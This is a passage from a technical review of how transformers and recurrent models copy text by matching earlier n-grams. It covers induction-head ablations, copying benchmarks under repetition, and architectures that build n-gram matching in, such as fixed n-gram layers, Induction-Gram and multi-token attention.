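Here $s$ is a hash function, which turns each sequence of $n$ tokens into an identifying vector. To write token $j$, the algorithm finds the position where $k_i = q_j$ and outputs $x_i$. It copies the first $n$ tokens by position, because there are not yet enough copied tokens to match. (The printed loop over keys starts at $i = n+2$. That fits the proof, where a BOS token takes the first position, but if $x_1$ is the first source token, the loop has to start at $n+1$.)

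The first layer gathers tokens by a different method from the lag heads described earlier. It uses a positional scheme called Hard-ALiBi, which masks some heads so that each attends equally to a fixed number of recent tokens and to nothing else. If $h_t$ is the average of the latest $t$ tokens at position $i$, then

$$x_{i-t} = (t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t$$

so subtracting one scaled average from the next isolates a single token. Windows of 1 to $n+1$ tokens supply everything that an $n$-token match needs. The second layer then behaves like the soft-matching head with a very large $\beta$. For the first $n$ steps, extra position flags link step $t$ of the copy to token $t$ of the source.

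Theorem 2.3 states the guarantee. For every $n$ there is a transformer of depth 2 and dimension $O(n \log D)$, where $D$ is the number of ordinary tokens, such that for all lengths $2n \le L \le D^n$ and every distribution $\mathcal{D}_L$ of strings of length $L$,

$$\text{err}_{\mathcal{D}_L} < p_{n\text{-gram}}(\mathcal{D}_L)$$

The left side is the probability that at least one of the first $L$ output tokens differs from the source. The right side is the probability that the source contains the same $n$-token sequence twice. The printed inequality is strict but should allow equality, since both sides can be zero. The printed formula for $p_{n\text{-gram}}$ compares $n+1$ tokens but should compare $n$, to match the definition's wording and the later proof.

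For uniformly random strings, Lemma 2.4 adds that

$$p_{n\text{-gram}}(\mathcal{D}_L) < L^2 D^{-n}$$

For a string of 300 letters, this bound is about 20% for $n = 4$ and 0.8% for $n = 5$, roughly twice the true probabilities. With $n = 10$, it stays below 1% for a string of a million letters. Doubling the prefix length from 5 to 10 therefore allows a random string to be more than 3,000 times as long. The theorem gives only a very weak guarantee for text with long repeats.

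### What trained transformers match

Jelassi and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The model with Hard-ALiBi copied almost perfectly at every length. Models with ALiBi, which penalises attention to distant tokens, or with no positional encoding gradually got worse as the strings got longer. Those with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the most common encoding in large language models, did much worse on long strings.

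Jelassi and colleagues tested how many tokens the Hard-ALiBi model matched by overwriting part of each random string with a copy of another part, so that the same $n$-gram occurred twice, usually before different letters. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to fall at five. They conclude that the model relies on something like five-token matching. Its accuracy by string length was also close to that of a perfect five-token matcher.

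Only about 34% of random 1,000-letter strings have no repeated four-letter sequence, but 96% have no repeated five-letter sequence. A model that copies such strings almost perfectly therefore can't be matching only the preceding four letters.

The architecture may have influenced the match length, however, and a different mask might have led to a different length. The team tried between two and ten masked heads and got the best results with six. The construction needs exactly six windows, of one to six tokens, to match five tokens. The experiment measured only the model's output, so it does not show which heads did the matching.

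The success at 20 times the training length does not extend to pretrained models in general. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) reports a similar test in which pretrained transformers learned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings, then fell abruptly beyond a length that varied by model. Accidental matches alone would normally cause a more gradual decline, so position or capacity probably limits these models too.

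### Removing induction heads

No published experiment appears to have tested long-prefix heads directly by removing them, leaving the one-token heads in place, and measuring copying accuracy at each prefix length. The closest work is two studies of serial recall, the ability to continue a list in its original order.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) cued models with either one token or two. In the one-token experiment, the same token appeared many times among random ones and again at the end of the prompt. The models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed it earlier. The researchers then removed the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads with the highest induction scores from four transformers with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads, this reduced the probability of those following tokens more than removing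 random heads did. The differences were small, with a median of 0.0035 percentage points and a maximum of 0.023.

The two-token experiment is more relevant to prefix length. The prompt contained five short "episodes", such as B A H, C A F and X A M, with 200 random tokens between them. It ended with the first two tokens of one episode, such as X A. Matching only A supports all five endings equally, while matching X A supports only M. The transformers usually gave the correct ending the highest probability, with smaller peaks at the other four, as a graded match would produce.

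Removing the high-scoring heads often spread the probability more evenly over the five endings. Removing only one-token heads should weaken all five without making them more equal, so some of the removed heads probably used the older token. But the study ranks heads by a single induction score and does not separate them by prefix length. Removing 50 or 100 random heads also sometimes disturbed the predictions.

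The second study, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), includes a real copying task. The prompt contains nine lists of 14 letters, each with its copy, and a tenth list for the model to copy. No letter occurs twice in a list, so matching one token would be enough to find the right position if the model could ignore the other lists. If it can't, the current letter has about 10 accidental matches in the nine earlier lists and their copies, while the last two letters as a pair have about 0.4. These numbers are close to those for 300 random letters, so longer matching should help considerably.

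Removing high-scoring induction heads from Llama and Qwen models hurt their copying more than removing random heads did. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task. Each head had a single score from repeated random tokens, which does not measure how long a prefix the head matches. The ablations by Feucht and colleagues don't show how prefix length affects copying either, because they group heads by whether they copy tokens or concepts.

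The strings with inserted duplicates would suit the missing experiment. If a model relies on long-prefix heads to copy from the right position, removing them should reduce accuracy only slightly on strings without repeats and much more on strings where a short sequence occurs twice.

### Repetition beyond any fixed length

Matching fails on some strings at every practical prefix length. Suppose a source contains a run of 100 a's and then a b. Five a's in a row are followed by another a 95 times and by the b once, so a five-token copier gives the b about 1% of its attention and will almost never leave the run. In a string made of a single letter, every match leads to the correct next letter, but the copier cannot tell from the matches when to stop. The guarantee of Jelassi and colleagues does not cover stopping, because it counts only the first $L$ tokens.

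Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, trained transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them with long runs. The table gives the share of strings near that length that each model copied perfectly, including the end marker:

| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 5% |
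| RoPE | 97% | 81% | 26% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 93% | 12% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| VO-rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models with Hard-ALiBi, which Jelassi and colleagues designed for n-gram matching, copied random letters perfectly but did poorly on runs. Models with ALiBi and RoPE did much better on runs, probably because these encodings give a model more information about position. The RoPE results on single-letter strings varied widely when training was repeated.

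Guo and colleagues' method, VO-rotation, copies by position, without matching any tokens. Its first layer encodes each token's distance from the start of the source or of the copy, and its second layer attends to the corresponding source position. Four heads encode the distance modulo 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the four remainders together uniquely identify every distance below 5,005, the product of the moduli. Accuracy on random letters was near perfect up to 5,000 and close to zero just beyond 5,005, which is strong evidence that the models used position. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the architectures and training budgets differed.

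Large language models have similar trouble. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings made up of only two symbols. Even if such a string is random, keeping the error below 1% on 300 tokens takes 24 matching tokens by the bound in Lemma 2.4, compared with five for an alphabet of 26 letters. The test strings also contained many repeats, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer strings.

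In another test, the team repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped some tokens at random. Copying became less accurate as more blocks survived intact. This suggests that the model copies by matching earlier tokens, because flipped tokens make positions in the string easier to distinguish, which wouldn't help a model that copied by counting positions.

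Wen and colleagues suspect that language models combine position and matching when they copy. In a small two-layer RoPE model, they found that the first layer attended both to the markers around the source, which can supply position, and to tokens at fixed distances, as matching requires. On a string that the model failed to copy, the last head attended to the right place but also to wrong tokens at regular intervals nearby. These attention maps come from a tiny model, so they make the explanation plausible for large models but don't confirm it.

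### Recurrent and hybrid models

Matching requires access to the earlier text. A transformer keeps a key and value for every token, while a recurrent model compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model whose state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits fails to copy more than half of random strings of length $L$.

For 300 letters, that is about 1,400 bits, far less than real models have. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound therefore can't explain failures on short strings. Their experiments show that recurrent models also have trouble learning to use the space. On strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about 100 times fewer training examples than Mamba, a type of recurrent model called a state space model. Mamba's accuracy also dropped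 to zero almost as soon as strings exceeded the training length.

Two lookup tasks separate storage from matching. In the first, the model reads a string, then an n-gram from it, and has to output what followed the n-gram in the string. Transformers trained on up to 30 tokens lost little accuracy at 100, while recurrent models did poorly. In the second, the n-gram comes first, so the model can search for it while reading the string. The recurrent models had perfect accuracy on longer strings in this task and outperformed two of the transformers. Evidently, they can match several tokens when they don't have to store the whole string first.

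The same gap appeared in pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models two copies of a passage from the web and the first word of a third. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied long passages much better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words lowered the accuracy of both, but Mamba's more, and even the largest Mamba copied no 300-token passage correctly. The smallest Pythia was also better than the largest Mamba at finding a phone number in lists of 70 or more names and numbers. None of these tests varied the prefix length, so they compare memory and retrieval as a whole.

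Bajaj and colleagues found that state space models, like transformers, favour the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the two-token experiment, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba chose the right episode less reliably than the transformers did. Removing the 5% of Mamba's channels that contributed most to recall cut the one-token signal by 98% and the two-token signal by 64%, while removing random channels cut them by 6% and 27%. Much of both signals therefore depends on a small part of the state, although that part need not work like an induction head.

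Hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, recover much of what pure recurrent models lose. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) tested the transformer Olmo 3 7B against a closely matched hybrid. The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better, by 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Its advantage was close to zero on long repeated n-grams, possibly because both models are nearly certain of the next token there, which leaves little room for a difference. In smaller development runs, models with attention did better than a pure recurrent network on tokens that copying could predict.

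*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a hybrid of one Mamba layer and one attention layer can solve a selective copying task with little memory. The Mamba layer remembers the latest number in the text, and the attention layer copies the token that many positions back, so this hybrid, too, copies by position.

Single-token lookups are now too easy to distinguish between hybrid architectures. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that many score almost perfectly on simple associative recall, so it uses phone books instead, where each name and number spans several tokens. *Retrievit* (2026) notes that developers often choose the ratio of recurrent to attention layers by overall loss, which can hide differences in recall.

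### When a longer match hurts

An exact $n$-token copier has no full match for its first $n$ predictions, because the latest $n$ tokens still include the instruction or marker that came before the copy. Falling back on shorter matches helps only gradually. With 300 random letters, attention to the right place is about 9% after one copied letter, 81% after two and 99% after three. To start reliably, the model needs position information, like the flags in the construction, or a shared cue, such as the same opening quotation mark before the source and the copy, which can serve as the first matching token.

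Edits cause a similar problem in the middle of a copy. If the copier replaces one token, by mistake or because the task requires a correction, the new token stays among the latest $n$ for the next $n$ predictions and prevents an exact match each time. Partial matches can help, but it depends on the edit. In the table, the source is A B C D E F and the head compares three tokens:

| Edit | Copied so far | Correct next token | Supported by the latest token | Supported by the two older tokens |
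|---|---|---|---|---|
| X replaces C | A B X | D | nothing | D |
| C left out | A B D | E | E | D |
| X added after B | A B X | C | nothing | D |

If the copy replaces a token, a gapped match still finds the right place in the source. If the copy omits a token, matching the latest token works better, so a head has to give that token more weight than the two older tokens together. If the copy inserts a token, both methods fail until the copy returns to the source's wording.

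For replacements, the benefit can be large. Suppose a head compares five letters with equal weight among 300 random ones. After one replaced letter, the right place still matches on four of the five, while on average only 0.003 other places match as well. An additive score would therefore rank the right place first about 99.7% of the time. Back-off to the longest unbroken match would usually fail, because the new letter matches about 11.5 places by chance.

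When a full match exists, mixing in shorter matches can reduce copying accuracy, depending on how the model chooses its output. If 90% of the probability comes from an unambiguous long match and 10% from one-token matches, the correct letter has a probability of about 91% at each step. A model that always outputs the most probable token, as in the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, would still copy all 300 letters. A model that samples from the probabilities would copy them all correctly about once in a trillion attempts.

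The mixture should therefore strongly favour long matches when they exist and otherwise rely on shorter ones. Separate heads could do this together. A head like 5.1 in GPT-2 Small would contribute most during an uninterrupted copy, and one like 5.5 would still find candidates just after an omission, when only the latest token matches.

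## What happens when n-gram matching is built in

Most experiments on induction heads remove something from a trained model, but researchers can also add a matching mechanism by hand and measure whether predictions improve. If a model that can already match one token predicts better when it can match two or three, the longer matches provide something it lacked.

Such a gain doesn't show that ordinary transformers match several tokens. It may even suggest that they do it poorly, because a model that had already learned to do it well would gain little from having it built in.

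### A fixed n-gram layer

Akyürek and colleagues turned the n-gram head from their trained transformer into a layer that always attends in the same way. It applies the exact-match rule directly to the input tokens, so it needs no queries, keys or copying heads. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h'_i = W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_j A(n)_{ij}\, h_j$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that enters the layer and $A(n)_{ij}$ divides attention evenly among the positions that follow an $n$-token match. Training adjusts $W_1$ and $W_2$, which determine what the layer does with the vectors it retrieves. It can't change where the layer attends.

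With layers of order 1, 2 and 3 in sequence, the rest of the model can learn how much to rely on each match length. The retrieved vectors come from earlier layers, so they can contain more than the identity of one token.

Unlike the soft matching that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, these layers give partial matches no weight.

### Gains on formal languages

Akyürek and colleagues first added these layers to RetNet and GLA, two recurrent architectures. RetNet lets old information fade at a constant rate, while GLA adjusts the rate to the input. They inserted the new layers after each model's first layer and trained the models on 2,500 problems from RegBench, the benchmark of randomly generated formal languages. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far a model's predictions are from the true next-symbol distribution, so lower is better.

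| Orders added | RetNet TVD | RetNet accuracy | GLA TVD | GLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 80.0% | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 0.310 | 81.4% | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 92.5% | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 94.0% | 0.207 | 94.6% |

An unmodified transformer had a TVD of 0.203 and an accuracy of 92.6%. With all three layers, both recurrent models came close to that TVD and exceeded that accuracy.

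GLA gained most from the one-token layer, but much of that gain may come from memory. The layer lets a recurrent model retrieve vectors from any earlier position, which its compressed state doesn't allow. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the model could store a tree of the n-grams seen so far instead of the whole text. In ordinary text, however, most three-token sequences in a passage differ from one another, so the tree would keep growing.

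Going from one matched token to two is better evidence about prefix length, because the model can already access earlier positions. Matching the second token lowered TVD by 0.081 in RetNet and 0.091 in GLA, and raised accuracy by 11 percentage points in both. Matching a third lowered TVD by only 0.012 and 0.004, respectively. This small gain is expected on RegBench because the last two symbols usually reveal the automaton's state.

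Each step also added a layer, and the experiment included no version with two or three one-token layers, so the exact share of the improvement due to longer matching is unknown. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation, since Akyürek and colleagues found that deeper versions of the non-transformer models overfitted and did no better on new problems.

The similar scores also don't mean that the modified models and the transformer make the same predictions. Adding the layers to the transformer would have shown whether its own matching leaves room for improvement on these languages.

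### Gains on ordinary text

The experiments on text did include a transformer. All the models had 340 million parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens. A set of three n-gram layers replaced the second layer of each model, and another set replaced the second-to-last. Each set had as many parameters as the standard transformer layer. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

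| Model | Unmodified | Six one-token layers | Orders 1, 2 and 3, twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | not reported | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 16.96 | not reported | 15.82 |

The GLA experiment includes a control that the RegBench experiment lacks. The two modified versions of GLA have the same number of layers and parameters and differ only in how many tokens they match. One-token layers lowered perplexity by 0.11, and the mixed set lowered it by 0.41, so about three quarters of the larger gain depended on matches of two or three tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether the second token or the third mattered more.

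The transformer gained the most, 1.14 points or 6.7%, but there was no one-token control, so that gain can't be credited to longer matching. Part of it could come from better one-token matching or from added depth, since three thin layers replaced each full one.

The transformer baseline was also weak. Without the n-gram layers, it did worse than both recurrent models, and with them it still did slightly worse than unmodified GLA. All the models used the same learning rate and other training settings, which may have suited GLA better. Poor tuning of the transformer may therefore have made the n-gram layers look more valuable than they are.

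Akyürek and colleagues conclude that current models are not good at learning n-gram heads from text, particularly at this size. The models may also just learn them slowly. Training lasted about 14,000 steps, and the built-in layers could find matches from the first step, whereas an ordinary transformer has to develop copying and matching heads together. If the built-in layers only provide a head start, their advantage should shrink with longer training. Loss curves from a longer run would help test this, as would measuring loss separately on tokens where a one-token match leaves several candidates and a longer match leaves one.

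### Matching earlier states in reinforcement learning

In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) used the same layer outside language. They added it to a 20-million-parameter transformer that learns new tasks from its own recent experience. Their baseline, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer on records of other reinforcement-learning algorithms as they improve. The trained model then improves on an unfamiliar task as its context fills up, with no change to its weights.

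Each "token" here combines the last action, the reward and the current state. In grid worlds, the layer looks for identical states or identical combinations of all three. In 3D environments, where two views of the same place are rarely identical pixel for pixel, a separate network first converts each image into a 4 × 4 grid of code numbers. Two images match if all 16 numbers are the same.

In a grid world where the agent has to find a hidden target, random search found near-optimal hyperparameter settings after about 20 attempts with the n-gram layer and more than 400 without it. In a harder task, where the agent has to find a key and then a door, the model with the layer learned from 100 training tasks, while the baseline levelled off at a lower score.

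Zisman and colleagues say their method needs 27 times less data, based on their 7.5 million recorded steps and the 204.8 million used in the original work on Algorithm Distillation. That earlier dataset may have been larger than necessary, so the ratio doesn't measure how much data each method needs. In another comparison, they found similar performance with 128 training goals instead of 512, a fourfold reduction.

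They also tested prefix length and the matches themselves in a 3D version of the target task. The scores are the expected best result of a random search over settings:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No n-gram layer | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| Shuffled matches | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| Matches of one | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Matches of up to two | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
| Matches of up to three | 0.76 ± 0.05 |

The shuffled version has the extra layer but attends to the wrong positions, and it did no better than the baseline. This is strong evidence that correct matches produced the gain. Akyürek and colleagues report no such control for text.

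Longer matches, however, made no clear difference. One likely reason is that the current view already shows most of what the agent needs to know about its position. The task with the key is a better test of longer matches, because whether the agent already has the key depends on what happened before. For that task, Zisman and colleagues let the random search choose between maximum lengths of one and two, but they don't report scores for each length.

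### A language model made from matches

In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) used matching as the main predictor. They started from Infini-gram, an n-gram model that finds the longest match for the end of the prompt in a large reference corpus and counts what came next. They added a hand-built induction head that searches the prompt itself, up to 1,024 tokens. They wanted a language model whose every prediction can be traced to particular passages.

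The head has two modes, exact and fuzzy. The exact mode uses the longest match in the prompt. The fuzzy mode compares the latest stretch of text with every earlier stretch of the same length and gives each a similarity between 0 and 1, which counts as a fractional match. A small transformer with three or four layers computes the similarity. It learned from a larger language model to rate two passages as similar if they lead to similar predictions, even if they share few tokens.

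The combined model, Induction-Gram, uses the longer of the exact matches from the prompt and the corpus, and prefers the prompt if they tie. If neither match is longer than eight tokens, it uses the fuzzy mode. (The limit is nine with the tokenizer of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta.) The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct on three text datasets:

| Method | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
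|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches in the prompt | 36.7% | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Fuzzy matches in the prompt | 41.1% | 25.2% | 38.7% |
| Infini-gram, 9 billion tokens | 16.7% | 25.5% | 22.7% |
| Induction-Gram, same corpus | 41.8% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | 46.9% | 39.0% | 52.3% |

On two of the three datasets, exact matches in a prompt of about a thousand tokens predicted the next token better than matches in a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Fuzzy matching helped most when the longest exact match was shorter than three tokens, which was common. A short exact match is therefore weak evidence about the next token, and the wider context can improve the prediction.

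Adding the induction head can also lower accuracy, which fell from 39.3% to 38.0% on FineWeb with a reference corpus of 383 billion tokens. The high threshold may be the cause. The model uses only corpus matches longer than nine tokens, but a corpus that large can provide reliable counts for much shorter contexts.

Kim and colleagues found two other uses for the matcher. It can draft several tokens for a large model to check at once, which cut the time per token for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on BabyLM from 71.2 to 31.4 milliseconds. In a brain-imaging study, matching earlier parts of a story raised the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses in the listener by 20% over the interpretable baseline.

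The results show how accurate explicit matching can be, but because the model was built to match, they can't show whether GPT-2 gets its accuracy the same way. The fuzzy mode is also only partly interpretable. A reader can see which passages a prediction came from, but would have to interpret another transformer to learn why they count as similar.

### Attention scores that combine several tokens

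A less rigid approach gives the model the means to match several tokens and lets training decide whether to use them. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, changed the attention score so that it combines several queries with several keys:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r}\sum_{t} \theta_{r,t}\; q_{i-r} \cdot k_{j-t}$$

(The usual scaling constant is left out, and terms that would use future keys are zero.) Each head learns its own grid of weights $\theta$, called a kernel. In the main experiments, the kernel covers the latest six queries and the eleven keys around position $j$.

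One choice of weights gives exactly the score of a soft-matching head. Suppose queries and keys encode only their own tokens, and $\theta_{r,t}$ is zero except where $t = r + 1$. The score then compares $x_i$ with $x_{j-1}$, $x_{i-1}$ with $x_{j-2}$, and so on. With a kernel of this size, a single layer can match up to five tokens without needing an earlier head to copy anything. The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues tested are a smaller version of the same idea, with one query and two keys.

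Golovneva and colleagues first tested multi-token attention on a toy task with up to 50 blocks of random letters, in which the model has to find the one block that contains two given letters. When the model had to output the whole five-letter block, a standard four-layer transformer had an average error of 51.6%, compared with 0.1% for multi-token attention. The transformer's error varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 43.1 points, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning the solution reliably. The two letters can appear in any order, so the task tests whether a model can combine two searches, which is easier than matching a prefix in order.

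They then trained models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens of text. Average perplexity fell about 1.4%, from 11.25 to 11.09. The fixed layers gave a larger gain in a smaller transformer trained on a fifteenth of the data, but the designs and baselines differ too much to show that the benefit shrinks with scale.

The full method also mixes the attention of neighbouring heads and normalises each head's output. With normalisation but no head mixing, perplexity was 11.23 at two kernel sizes and 11.31 at the largest, so combining queries and keys did little for perplexity on its own, though it may still help alongside head mixing.

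Retrieval improved much more. In one test, the researchers hid four short facts in a text of about 2,000 tokens and asked for one of them. Accuracy was 56.4% for the standard transformer and 65.1% for the full method. Removing normalisation from the full method raised accuracy to 92.6%, though it made perplexity slightly worse. Models with similar average perplexity can therefore differ greatly in how well they find a specific passage.

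The kernels provide some evidence of longer matching. At least one learned a diagonal pattern, which raises attention where a sequence of query tokens matches a sequence of keys. On the retrieval test, the head with this kernel attended most to the fact about the right city, "The magic number of San Francisco is 8". Many other kernels remained close to ordinary attention, with nearly all the weight on one query and one key.

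So training can find ordered matching when the architecture makes it easy. It is less clear whether this head works as an induction head. A diagonal centred on positions $i$ and $j$ makes the head attend to the last matching token. The head would attend to the token after it only if each key already contained information about the token before it. Golovneva and colleagues leave a closer study of the kernels to later work. Setting the diagonal's older entries to zero in the trained model would show whether retrieval depends on them.
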